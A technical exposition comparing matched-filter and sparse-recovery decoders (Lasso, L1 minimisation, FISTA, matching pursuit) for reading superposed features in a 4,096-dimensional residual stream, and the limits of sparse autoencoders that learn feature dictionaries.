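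### The Lasso's threshold on typical inputs

For active sets chosen independently of a random dictionary, Wainwright found exactly where the Lasso begins to identify the support. With normally distributed entries and independent noise, the threshold is

d > 2k log(m − k) + k + 1

The theorem describes the limit in which k, d − k and m − k all grow without bound. Above the threshold by any fixed percentage of its main term, the probability of recovering the correct support and signs approaches one. Below it by any fixed percentage, that probability approaches zero for every choice of λ that doesn't increase with the problem size.

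We can derive the threshold from the Lasso's shrinkage. Suppose the decoder has found the right support and there is no noise. The penalty makes the fitted values too small, which leaves a remainder of length about λ√(kd/(d − k)). An inactive feature's direction is random relative to this remainder, so their dot product has a standard deviation of λ√(k/(d − k)). The largest of the m − k dot products is about √(2 log(m − k)) times that. The Lasso keeps all the inactive features at zero if this largest value is below λ. Dividing both sides by λ and rearranging gives d − k > 2k log(m − k).

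This condition doesn't depend on the active features' values, so a strong feature doesn't raise the required width as it did for the matched filter. The condition also has no √log k term, because that term came from active features interfering with one another, and the Lasso fits them jointly.

Noise adds a second source of false readings. The penalty λ must be well above the largest chance overlap between the noise and an inactive direction, but well below the weakest active value. In the worked case of 50 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions, noise of 0.05 per coordinate means λ must be at least about 0.32, by the same calculation. At that penalty, the decoder easily recovers an active feature with the value 1 but sets one with the value 0.2 to zero.

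Wainwright's simulations used 128, 256 and 512 features, with 200 trials per setting. Success rose rapidly around the predicted width, and the rise became steeper as the number of features grew. He also analyzes dictionaries whose directions overlap systematically. The required width still grows at the same rate if the active directions don't predict any inactive direction too well, but the theorem then leaves a gap between the widths that guarantee failure and those that guarantee success.

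### The Donoho–Tanner transition

Without noise, L1 minimisation can recover the exact values at a smaller width. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, located the transition at

d ≈ 2k log(m/d)

for typical inputs, when m is much larger than d but log m is much smaller than d. The formula is the same whether or not feature values can be negative. Other papers, including that of Li and colleagues, quote it as 2k log(m/k), which agrees in the limit but not at realistic sizes. For 50 active features out of a million, the original form gives about 720 dimensions and the restated one about 990.

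Donoho and Tanner obtained the result from the geometry of polytopes. The codes whose entries have absolute values that add up to 1 form the surface of a many-sided solid in m dimensions, and each choice of k active features and their signs corresponds to one of its faces. The dictionary projects this solid into d dimensions. L1 minimisation recovers the codes on a face if and only if the face stays on the surface after projection. Success therefore depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on how strong they are.

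In this view, a guarantee for typical inputs requires that nearly all faces survive, and a guarantee for every input requires that all of them do.

| Requirement on L1 or Lasso | Width needed | 50 active features out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, typical inputs, no noise | 2k log(m/d) | about 720 |
| Correct support, typical inputs, small noise | 2k log(m − k) + k + 1 | about 1,430 |
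| Exact values, every input, no noise, values of either sign | 2ek log(m/(d√π)) | about 1,600 |
| Exact values, every input, no noise, no negative values | 2ek log(m/(2d√π)) | about 1,440 |

Covering every input therefore multiplies the width that L1 minimisation needs by at most about e (roughly 2.72), compared with a factor of order k for a linear readout. The last two widths are somewhat too low, because the every-input formulas underestimate the required width and approach the true thresholds slowly.

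The gap between the first two rows has the same cause as the false value of λ in the five-feature example. Between about 720 and 1,430 dimensions, a Lasso with a small λ and no noise gets the active values almost right but gives some inactive features small positive or negative values. Those values disappear only when λ reaches zero.

Ruling out negative values helps more when there are fewer total features per dimension. With half as many dimensions as features, L1 minimisation recovers typical inputs with up to 0.38 active features per dimension if values can have either sign, and 0.56 if they can't be negative. To recover every input, the limits drop to 0.09 and 0.13.

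Donoho and Tanner tested the typical-input formula in 44,000 experiments with 10,000 features and widths of 10 to 100. The success rate changed abruptly near the predicted line, even at these small widths. The proofs assume normally distributed dictionary entries, but Donoho and Tanner later ran extensive experiments with other kinds of random matrices (*Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, 2009). The results were consistent with the same transition as problems grow large, but ruled out exact agreement at finite sizes.

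### Why the transition is sharp

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, explain the abruptness geometrically. L1 minimisation fails if some nonzero change v to the true code leaves the activation the same (Av = 0) without increasing the sum of absolute values. The changes with Av = 0 form a subspace of dimension m − d, which is randomly oriented if the dictionary is random. The changes that don't increase the sum form a cone around the true code. Recovery succeeds when the subspace and the cone meet only at zero.

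Two random subspaces of an m-dimensional space share a line if their dimensions add up to more than m, and otherwise they almost never do. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that cones behave in nearly the same way, with a "statistical dimension" in place of the ordinary one. A cone's statistical dimension is the average squared length of the projection onto it of a vector of independent standard normal values. For a subspace, this equals the ordinary dimension. L1 minimisation therefore switches from failure to success when the width d passes the statistical dimension of its cone.

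The proof starts from an exact formula for the probability that a cone and a randomly rotated cone meet. The formula describes each cone by m + 1 nonnegative weights, one for each dimension from 0 to m, that add up to 1. For a subspace, all the weight is on one dimension. Amelunxen and colleagues showed that for any cone, the weight concentrates around the average dimension, called the statistical dimension.

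For a code with k active features, the statistical dimension is very close to the smallest value, over all τ, of

k(1 + τ²) + (m − k) · average of max(|g| − τ, 0)²

where g is a standard normal value. An active feature costs 1 + τ² dimensions, while an inactive one costs something only when a normal value happens to exceed τ. A larger τ makes the active features more expensive and the inactive ones cheaper. For 50 active features out of a million, the best τ is about 3.4. The active features then account for about 630 dimensions and all the inactive ones together for about 80, so the total of about 710 is close to the 720 from the Donoho–Tanner formula.

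The general theorem shows only that the transition's width is at most of order √m. For a million features and a 1 percent failure rate, this allows a margin of almost 7,000 dimensions on either side, which is too wide to be informative for a stream with 4,096 dimensions. The evidence for a narrow transition at practical sizes comes from simulations.

### Limits for unrestricted decoders

With unlimited computation and exact activations, far fewer dimensions would be enough. Donoho and Tanner point out that 2k + 1 random dimensions determine every code with k active features. The decoder tries sets of k features until one reproduces h exactly. With 50 active features out of a million, this takes only 101 dimensions, but there are more than 10²³⁵ sets to try.

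Even with unlimited computing power, such a code would be extremely fragile. Each wrong set of 50 features spans a 50-dimensional subspace of the 101-dimensional stream, and there are so many sets that some of these subspaces come very close to h by chance. By a rough count, the nearest is about one part in 100,000 of the length of h away. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can change an entry by up to 0.4 percent, hundreds of times more. The lower bound of order k log(m/k) doesn't apply to exhaustive search because it holds only for stable recovery.

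A network could also abandon linear storage. Li and colleagues describe a code with 2k numbers that allows a very simple readout. Number the features from 1 to m and form the polynomial

p(y) = the product of (y − j)² over all active features j

If features 2 and 5 are active, the polynomial is p(y) = (y − 2)²(y − 5)², which is 0 at y = 2 and y = 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number. The network stores all of its coefficients except the leading one, which is always 1. To read feature i, the network evaluates p(i), a weighted sum of the stored numbers plus a constant, and checks whether it is below ½. The k² bound for linear readouts doesn't apply because the stored vector is not a sum of feature directions.

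This code needs only 100 numbers for 50 active features. But if the active features are numbered around 500,000, the constant term alone is about 10⁵⁷⁰, and the readout must still distinguish 0 from 1. Li and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the number of dimensions by counting the patterns that a given number of threshold units can produce. With one unit per feature, this gives at least 33 dimensions for the worked case.

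Without any restriction on the readout, even this limit disappears, because a single real number with enough digits can encode every active feature. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes only about 780 bits, while 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The residual stream is therefore limited by the need to read the features with little computation and despite small errors, rather than by raw storage. The thresholds of order k log(m/k) are a better guide to this limit.

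### The assumptions behind recovery

All the guarantees for linear storage assume that h is close to Az for a sparse z. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the additive part of this assumption. It reports that, in a vision transformer, the representation of an image with two objects was close to the sum of the objects' separate representations. This doesn't show that the sum has few terms.

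A long tail of weak features can make the guarantees useless. Suppose 50 features have the value 1 and all the others have the value 0.0001. With random directions, the weak features together add a vector of length about 0.1 to the activation, compared with about 7 for the main features. But their absolute values add up to 100, so the term ‖r‖₁/√k in the guarantee for iterative hard thresholding is about 14. The guarantee multiplies this term by 5, which gives an error bound of about 70, ten times the length of the code. The decoder would probably do much better on such a tail, but the every-input theorem doesn't guarantee this.

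Noise causes a similar gap. A standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate hardly affected the matched filter, but over 4,096 dimensions it gives the noise a total length of 3.2. Five times that is 16, again more than the length of the code. The theorem must hold even for noise that resembles features, whereas random noise lies almost entirely outside the span of any 50 directions. Wainwright's analysis uses this property, so it is more informative when the unmodelled part of an activation is random. If that part instead contains features missing from the dictionary, the theorem's pessimistic bound may be the relevant one.

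The dictionary must also keep feature directions apart. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, as those for "Christmas" and "December" might, the restricted isometry constant exceeds the limit of 0.41 for L1 minimisation. One such pair removes the whole dictionary's guarantee of recovery on every input, although the decoder may still recover every other feature easily.

Most importantly, the decoder must know the feature directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish finding the code with a known dictionary from finding the dictionary itself, and restricted isometry helps only with finding the code. Errors in the directions limit how much the decoder can subtract. If the decoder's direction for a feature has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, even the best subtraction leaves 44 percent of that feature's contribution, which interferes with the other readings.

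## Matched filter and recovery compared on the same stored features

With a width of 4,096 and one million stored features, the Lasso can handle a little more than twice as many active features as the matched filter on typical inputs where those features are equally strong. The gap is far larger if the decoder has to succeed on every input, or if some active features are much weaker than others.

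### How many features can be active at a width of 4,096

| Decoder and guarantee | Width needed | Type of condition | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter, every input, readings within 0.5 | 16k² log m | sufficient | 4 |
| Matched filter, typical inputs, cutoff at one half | 8k log(m − k) | threshold | 37 |
| Matched filter, typical inputs, best cutoff | 2k(√log k + √log(m − k))² | threshold | about 62 |
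| Lasso, typical inputs, correct support, small noise | 2k log(m − k) + k + 1 | threshold | 143 |
| L1 minimisation, every input, exact values, no noise | 2ek log(m/(d√π)) | threshold, optimistic at this size | about 150 |
| L1 minimisation, typical inputs, exact values, no noise | 2k log(m/d) | threshold | about 372 |

The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the first row requires 16 × 13.8 = 221 dimensions for each unit of k², which limits k² to 18.5. The Lasso needs 2 × 13.8 + 1 = 28.6 dimensions per active feature, which allows 143 active features. Without the k + 1 term, the limit would be 148. For exact values on typical inputs, the logarithm is only log(1,000,000/4,096) = 5.5, so each active feature needs 11 dimensions. The best-cutoff formula has k on both sides, so k has to be found by trial and error. At k = 62, the formula gives 124 × (2.03 + 3.72)², or about 4,100 dimensions.

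The condition in the first row guarantees that a suitable dictionary exists for four active features, but doesn't rule out five. For random directions, the normal approximation puts the matched filter's every-input limit at about six. The typical-input rows give thresholds for random dictionaries, so each row's decoder usually fails if k is well above the stated value. The table omits Garg and colleagues' general lower bound for linear readouts because its constant is unknown.

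The uncorrected limits in the table are a fair basis for comparison because the success rates there are similar. The matched filter reads about 83 percent of inputs without error with 62 active features, and the Lasso succeeds on about 86 percent with 143. The finite-size correction used earlier raises these limits to about 83 and 164 features, where the success rates are only about 16 percent for the matched filter and 37 percent for the Lasso.

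### The ratio on typical inputs

Dividing the matched filter's threshold by the main term of the Lasso's gives

(1 + √(log k / log(m − k)))²

This ratio lies between 1 and 4. It approaches 4 when log k is nearly as large as log m, because the extremes of the active features are then almost as large as those of the inactive ones. It falls slowly toward 1 as log m grows relative to log k. With 50 active features, the ratio is 2.7 for ten thousand stored features, 2.3 for a million and 1.9 for 10¹².

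Statisticians have also compared the matched filter with the Lasso. They call the matched filter marginal regression because it relates the outcome to each variable separately. *An Estimation Theoretic Approach for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in the Noisy Setting* (2009) notes that the matched filter follows the same scaling law as the Lasso if the signal-to-noise ratio and the ratio of smallest to average activation are fixed. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (2009) examines whether there is strong reason to prefer the Lasso, which had largely displaced marginal regression, an older method that takes less computation. It derives conditions under which marginal regression also identifies the right variables with high probability.

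The limit of 4 applies to the Lasso's support threshold, not to every recovery decoder. Noiseless L1 minimisation handles about 372 active features, six times as many as the matched filter. Li and colleagues note that the width L1 minimisation requires becomes negligible compared with k log k as log k approaches log m. Some of this advantage remains when there is a little noise. *Thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2008), which applies a cutoff to an L1 solution, shows that order k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to find the correct signs if the signal-to-noise ratio grows at least as fast as log m.

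The ratio also looks different if we fix the number of active features and compare how many can be stored. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the matched filter's threshold allows about 300 million stored features, and the Lasso's allows about 4 × 10¹⁷. The number of stored features grows exponentially with d/k, so doubling the width roughly squares it. The choice of cutoff has a large effect for the same reason, and with a cutoff at one half the matched filter allows only about 28,000 features. Li and colleagues show that, when the number of stored features is very large, moving the cutoff to one half reduces it to roughly its fourth root.

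The matched filter also gets values wrong by about 12 percent when 62 features are active. But if it has identified the right features, one least-squares fit corrects their values, exactly if there is no noise. For either decoder, then, identifying the active features is harder than estimating their values.

### The example of 920 and 20,000 dimensions

The gap between linear and nonlinear decoding is often much larger in the literature because the results there are guarantees for every input. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' example with 100 active features out of a million, nonlinear recovery requires an estimated 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a width of 4,096 is enough only for nonlinear recovery.

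Both numbers come from formulas with unknown constants set to 1. The first is k log(m/k), or 100 × 9.21. The second is (k²/log k) log(m/k), Garg and colleagues' lower bound for linear readouts that must work on every input. The proof doesn't cover this example because it requires at least five million stored features when 100 are active, or about four million if features are only on or off.

We can replace these estimates with the thresholds for random dictionaries:

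| Requirement, for 100 active features out of a million | Linear readout | Recovery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published example, constants set to 1 | 20,000 | 920 | 22 |
| Correct support on typical inputs | 6,870 | 2,860 | 2.4 |
| Every input | about 740,000 | about 2,900 | about 250 |

In the last two rows, the linear column uses the matched filter. The recovery column uses the Lasso for typical inputs and noiseless L1 minimisation for every input. The 740,000 is a rough estimate for random directions, and a better dictionary might need less.

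A width of 4,096 is still too small for the matched filter on typical inputs, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly 5. With the best cutoff, the normal approximation predicts about six errors per input among a million decisions, with roughly four active features missed and two inactive ones wrongly detected. The filter would get every feature right on fewer than 1 percent of inputs, but its list of active features would usually be about 95 percent correct. The Lasso would identify all 100 active features on nearly every input.

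The published example therefore understates the width that L1 recovery needs and greatly overstates the width that a linear readout needs on typical inputs. Its main conclusion, that 4,096 dimensions are enough for recovery but not for a linear readout, holds in both cases for random directions. The thresholds don't support a 20-fold difference between the two widths on ordinary data, unless the active features combine very badly or differ greatly in strength.

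### Information rates on superposed codes

Experiments in hyperdimensional computing, which represents data structures as sums of random high-dimensional vectors, provide a direct comparison of the matched filter and recovery. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) stored sequences of symbols in 500-dimensional vectors. They gave each symbol a random vector of +1 and −1 entries and reordered the entries to mark the symbol's position in the sequence. They then added up the vectors for all positions.

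This is the same storage model as h = Az, with one feature for each combination of symbol and position. A sequence of 50 symbols from an alphabet of 100 has 50 active features out of 5,000. Unlike in a residual stream, the decoder can rely on exactly one feature being active per position and on all active features having the same strength. So the matched filter can choose the symbol with the highest reading at each position, without a cutoff.

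They compared ten decoders with alphabets of 5, 15 and 100 symbols, using 20 random codebooks and 10 sequences per codebook at each sequence length. They measured the number of bits correctly decoded per dimension, with a deduction for errors.

| Alphabet size | Best earlier rate | Best rate in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

The earlier rates come from a 2021 study by Hersche and colleagues, which already included decoders that subtract interference, so the table understates the gain over a matched filter. The matched filter reaches at most about 0.3 bits per dimension with 5 symbols and 0.4 with 100, according to the normal approximation, which Kleyko and colleagues found to agree closely with their matched-filter experiments. The best decoders therefore extracted three to five times as much information from the same kind of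 code.

A corrected linear readout clearly helped with the smallest alphabet but hardly at all with the largest. This agrees with the earlier result that correction removes only about a fraction d/m of the interference. At the relevant sequence lengths, there are two or three features per dimension with 5 symbols and ten or more with 100.

Another group of decoders made an initial guess for every position, subtracted the estimated interference and guessed again. They did well until the initial guesses became too inaccurate, after which subtracting wrong symbols added interference and accuracy fell sharply. Matching pursuit, which subtracts only its most confident guess at each step, stayed accurate for longer and declined more gradually. The Lasso by itself kept nearly perfect accuracy for longer sequences than the linear readouts did. The best results came from hybrids that used the Lasso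 to choose which symbol to subtract next and a corrected linear readout to revise the rest.

The capacities at a width of 4,096 can be expressed in the same units, bits per dimension. Identifying which 62 of a million features are active takes about 950 bits, or 0.23 bits per dimension. The Lasso's 143 features correspond to 0.50 bits per dimension, and the 372 features of noiseless L1 minimisation correspond to 1.16. These capacities assume a correct result on most inputs, whereas the experimental rates allow some errors and benefit from the known structure of the sequences.

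In later work with the same setup, Angioli, Kymn and colleagues changed the code and used only the matched filter. Their paper, *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025), replaced ordinary numbers with a few discrete angles on a circle. Decoding was on average 7.6 percent more accurate than with 32-bit integers. They attribute the gain to adding components in a plane, which preserves more information than adding them along a line. Each component uses two real numbers during the addition, so the result doesn't show that a stream with one real number per dimension can store more.

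### Noise and inaccurate directions

The calculation behind the Lasso's threshold also gives rough estimates for less favourable conditions. Choosing the best penalty λ in each case gives the following limits on the number of active features:

| Condition, with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 | Matched filter | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, correct directions | 62 | 143 |
| Noise of 0.05 per coordinate | 52 | about 120 |
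| Noise of 0.1 per coordinate | 26 | about 50 |
| Decoder's directions have a cosine of 0.9 with the true ones | 51 | about 90 |
| Decoder's directions have a cosine of 0.5 with the true ones | 17 | about 20 |
| Half the active values are 1 and half are 0.2, no noise | 6 | 143 |

Noise reduces both limits, but the Lasso keeps a roughly twofold advantage. Li and colleagues' rule for the matched filter is that unrelated random content in the stream with squared length v² interferes as much as v² additional active features of value 1. Noise of 0.05 per coordinate has a squared length of about 10, so it lowers the matched filter's limit by about ten active features. The rule also covers features the readout isn't meant to detect, so a layer that reads only a quarter of the active features needs four times the width that those features would need on their own. A recovery decoder can avoid needing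 the extra width only if its dictionary includes the other features.

Inaccurate directions affect recovery more than they affect the matched filter. When the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.9, the matched filter's signal falls by 10 percent and its interference stays the same. The Lasso loses as much signal and also can't fully subtract the active features. At a cosine of 0.5, most of the activation is unexplained, and joint decoding has almost no advantage over the matched filter. These estimates assume that the errors are random and unrelated. They are consistent with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that an iterative decoder works almost perfectly with the true dictionary but doesn't fix a sparse autoencoder's failures when it uses the autoencoder's learned directions.

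In Kleyko and colleagues' experiments, the simplest decoders were the most robust. With the small alphabets, the matched filter was the first to rise above chance as heavy noise decreased, and matching pursuit based on it did at least as well as one of the hybrids. With 100 symbols, the decoders differed little in how they responded to noise. Another test limited each entry of the stored vector to a small range. When only −1, 0 and 1 were allowed, the single-step readouts performed best, because the vector was no longer close to a sum of the stored directions.

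### Unequal activations

The last row of the table shows the largest difference on typical inputs. The matched filter's limit falls from 62 to about 6, while the Lasso's noiseless threshold stays the same. The factor of at most 4 between the two decoders therefore applies only to equal activations. Otherwise, we multiply it by the ratio of the average squared activation to the smallest, which is 13 in this example.

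Noise removes most of this advantage for very weak features, whatever the decoder. Even a decoder that has subtracted all the other active features exactly must distinguish the remaining feature from a million chance overlaps between the noise and the inactive directions. For noise of 0.05 per coordinate, the largest of these overlaps is about 0.05 × √(2 log m), or 0.26. No decoder can therefore recover a feature with the value 0.2, and widening the stream doesn't help if the noise per coordinate stays the same.

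Fletcher and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. In the notation used earlier, every decoder fails, even with unlimited computation, if

d < 2/(MAR · SNR) · k log(m − k) + k − 1

Both this bound and the matched filter's requirement contain the factor 1/MAR, so when noise is strong, weak features increase the required width almost as much for the best possible decoder as for the matched filter. When few features are active compared with the number stored, the matched filter needs about 1 + SNR times the width in this bound. If the noise has as much energy as the signal, no decoder can therefore reduce the matched filter's required width by much more than a factor of two. If the signal has 100 times as much energy as the noise, the bound allows a decoder that needs far less width.

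Which recovery decoder works best also depends on the activations. Vompa says matching pursuit suits steeply decaying activations, where each active value is at most a fixed fraction of the next larger one. Methods that revise all the estimates together lag matching pursuit by less when many values are similar.

### Computing cost

Reading a million features with a matched filter takes 4,096 × 1,000,000 multiplications, or about 4 billion per token. Reading one feature takes only 4,096, and the other features don't have to be decoded. A recovery decoder can't skip the other features, because it has to estimate them to read one accurately.

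A hundred rounds of iterative thresholding take about as much compute as 200 matched filters. Matching pursuit needs about one matched filter per active feature, plus the least-squares fits, so its compute grows with k. Vompa notes that iterative hard thresholding can instead use a fixed number of rounds. A table of all dot products between features would greatly reduce the compute for each step of matching pursuit, but with a million features it would have 10¹² entries and take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each.

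Kleyko and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Their best hybrids needed several orders of magnitude more operations per symbol than the matched filter. The number of decoding steps was proportional to the sequence length for repeated subtraction and to its square for their version of matching pursuit.

A matched filter with a low cutoff can also discard most of the inactive features before the Lasso chooses among the rest, which statisticians call screening. With 143 equally strong active features, a cutoff of 0.3 keeps about 54,000 of the million candidates and loses an active feature on about 1 percent of inputs. Each later round then takes about one eighteenth of the computation. Screening works less well when activations are unequal, because a cutoff low enough to keep the weak features would also keep a large share of the inactive ones.

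## Reading when the feature directions must be learned

The matched filter and the recovery decoders all need the feature directions, but a researcher studying a trained network starts with only its activations. From these, the researcher has to estimate both the dictionary A and which features are active on each input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary and a one-step readout together. An SAE can miss a feature because it learned the wrong directions or because its readout can't separate the feature from interference, so a missed feature doesn't show that the stream has reached its capacity.

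### How a sparse autoencoder works

For an activation h, the SAE's encoder estimates the feature values as

ẑ = σ(Wᵀ(h − c) + b)

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = Dẑ + c

The columns of W are readout directions, and the columns of D are the learned feature directions. The vector b sets a cutoff for each reading, c is an offset shared by all inputs, and the function σ sets low readings to zero. Shi and colleagues call the entries of ẑ "latents" because the entries may not match the network's own features.

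Training uses a large sample of activations with no feature labels. Gradient descent adjusts W, D, b and c to bring ĥ close to h, while a penalty on the latents, or a limit on how many can be active, keeps ẑ sparse. The researcher chooses the number of latents.

The common types of SAE differ in σ. A ReLU SAE sets negative readings to zero. A JumpReLU SAE leaves readings above a cutoff unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Both compare one dot product with one cutoff for each latent, so the near-k² bound of Garg and colleagues applies to them. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings. Whether it keeps a reading depends on all the others, as Shi and colleagues note, so the proof for separate cutoffs doesn't cover it. But a TopK encoder still takes all its readings at once, without subtracting any interference.

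The Lasso has almost the same objective as an SAE with a penalty on absolute values. The Lasso finds the best code for each activation separately, whereas the SAE must use one formula for all of them. The SAE's approach is called amortised inference, because it does the heavy computation once, during training. The amortisation gap is the accuracy the SAE loses compared with solving each input separately.

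### Why the dictionary is harder to find than the code

Restricted isometry guarantees a unique sparse code only for a known dictionary. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary AM with the codes M⁻¹z produces exactly the same activations. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹z usually has many nonzero entries. It can't rule out a matrix that only reorders or rescales the features, but this does no harm. According to classical results that Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite, the data determine the dictionary up to such changes if the codes are sparse enough and the active sets vary enough.

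Text may not vary enough to separate the features. If two features are always active together with equal values, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, and no method can separate them. A subtler problem arises when one feature implies another. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1, and every text about dogs activates both with value 1. The true code then has two active features and a sum of absolute values of 2. An SAE could instead learn the direction (a₁ + a₂)/√2, which rebuilds the same activation with one latent at 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower for this wrong dictionary, in which the "animal" latent is active for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this failure absorption.

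More training doesn't solve this problem, because the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective than the correct one. Shi and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

### Feature combinations missing from the training data

A readout can also learn to rely on which features occur together. Take the three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with active values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the training data, feature 2 is always active, together with either feature 1 or feature 3. A linear probe is trained to detect whether z₁ exceeds ½. It can reach perfect training accuracy with a readout direction perpendicular to a₂ that gives z₁ − z₃, because features 1 and 3 never occur together in training. On new inputs where features 1 and 3 are both active,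 the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which z₁ exceeds ½. A recovery decoder with the correct directions would still get every value right, since at most two features are active.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues built larger tests on this principle. They stored between 50 and 10,000 features in random directions, with active values between 0 and 1. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The task was again to detect whether feature 1 exceeded ½. They also measured how well each method recovered the features overall, by pairing every true feature with one latent and averaging the correlations within the pairs.

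They compared SAEs with FISTA, the accelerated iterative solver for the Lasso. With the true dictionary, FISTA serves as an oracle that shows how much information the activations contain. A second version learned its own dictionary by alternating between solving for the codes and adjusting the directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

The oracle detected feature 1 in the new combinations with about 97 percent accuracy, regardless of the number of features. Its average correlation with the true features was also high, although the paper gives the minimum as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. With up to 500 features, FISTA with a learned dictionary was 92 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the activations. But its average correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, and its accuracy dropped below the probe's. SAE latents did not consistently improve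 on the raw activations at any size.

Adding training data helped only FISTA, the iterative method. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the average correlation for FISTA with a learned dictionary rose from about 0.5 after 100 examples to 0.98 after 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. The JumpReLU SAE's correlation fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

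A more powerful encoder didn't fix the problem either. In a test with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The SAE then recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it represented the new combination using only feature pairs that had appeared in training.

### Replacing the encoder but keeping the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two possible causes by keeping the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replacing their encoders with FISTA. The average correlation with the true features hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4. FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95, except at the largest sizes. They concluded that the dictionary limits SAEs more than the inference step does.

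The learned directions support this conclusion. With 5,000 features, their average cosine with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. At a cosine of 0.25, even the best possible subtraction leaves 97 percent of a feature's contribution in place, so an iterative decoder can remove almost no interference. The SAEs also activated mostly the wrong latents. The TopK SAE activated the correct number, about 10, but only 3 percent of them were right. The ReLU SAE activated about 120, of which fewer than 1 percent were right.

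However, with a better-chosen sparsity penalty, FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 on some dictionaries with 5,000 features. An appendix also describes consistent gains from the swap, especially on new combinations, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that the swap makes no meaningful difference.

TopK with 100 features is the most informative exception. Its learned directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on the new combinations. TopK's own encoder reached only 0.35 to 0.45 in the separate test of training data at the same size, and about half of the latents it activated were wrong. So the encoder was probably the main problem once the dictionary was nearly right. When the dictionary is very inaccurate, swapping in FISTA can't show how much a better encoder would help.

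It is unclear whether TopK keeps this advantage at larger sizes. The paper's text describes the advantage as vanishing, but a figure caption gives cosines above 0.9 at every size. At 100 features, starting from the TopK dictionary also sped up FISTA-based dictionary learning, which went from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. It took about 50 rounds to reach the same level from a random dictionary.

### The amortisation gap in language models

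Earlier work focused more on the encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team first ran an iterative decoder on frozen SAE dictionaries in 2024, and that O'Neill and colleagues formalised the amortisation gap in 2025. These studies found that replacing the encoder improved reconstruction of the activations.

Mendoza-Smith repeated this comparison with an unusual SAE that saves memory by limiting each learned direction to a few nonzero entries. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so apart from its biases it is a matched filter that keeps the k largest readings. Replacing this encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25 percent in every setting tested on Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

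The next table shows results for two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, each with 2,048 dimensions and 64 active latents. The score is the share of its performance that the model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros, and 1 means no loss of performance.

| Learned dictionary | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, matching pursuit | Llama, encoder | Llama, matching pursuit |
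|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 directions, 7 nonzero entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 16,384 directions, 30 nonzero entries each | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 16,384 directions, 102 nonzero entries each | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 816 unrestricted directions | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |
| 240 unrestricted directions | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |

Matching pursuit helped most with the overcomplete dictionaries. It added almost nothing when there were fewer directions than dimensions, where a linear readout can in principle cancel all the interference. The unrestricted SAEs also had separate encoder weights, which may explain part of this difference. On the same GPU, the encoder handled about 1.8 million tokens per second and matching pursuit about 13,000.

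These gains don't contradict the conclusion of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. An iterative decoder can reconstruct the activation more accurately by finding a better combination of wrong directions, without identifying the true features. Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so researchers usually have to rely on indirect measures such as reconstruction accuracy.

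Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested dictionaries learned with FISTA on real models, using eight text-classification datasets. For each method, they trained a classifier on its codes and measured the accuracy on new texts:

| Model | FISTA with its own dictionary | SAE | Classifier on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

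On Google's Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. But its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points on each model. The datasets didn't hold out any feature combinations, so the results don't show whether FISTA avoids the failures seen in the synthetic tests. FISTA also used its own dictionary, so its gains could come from better directions, better inference, or both.

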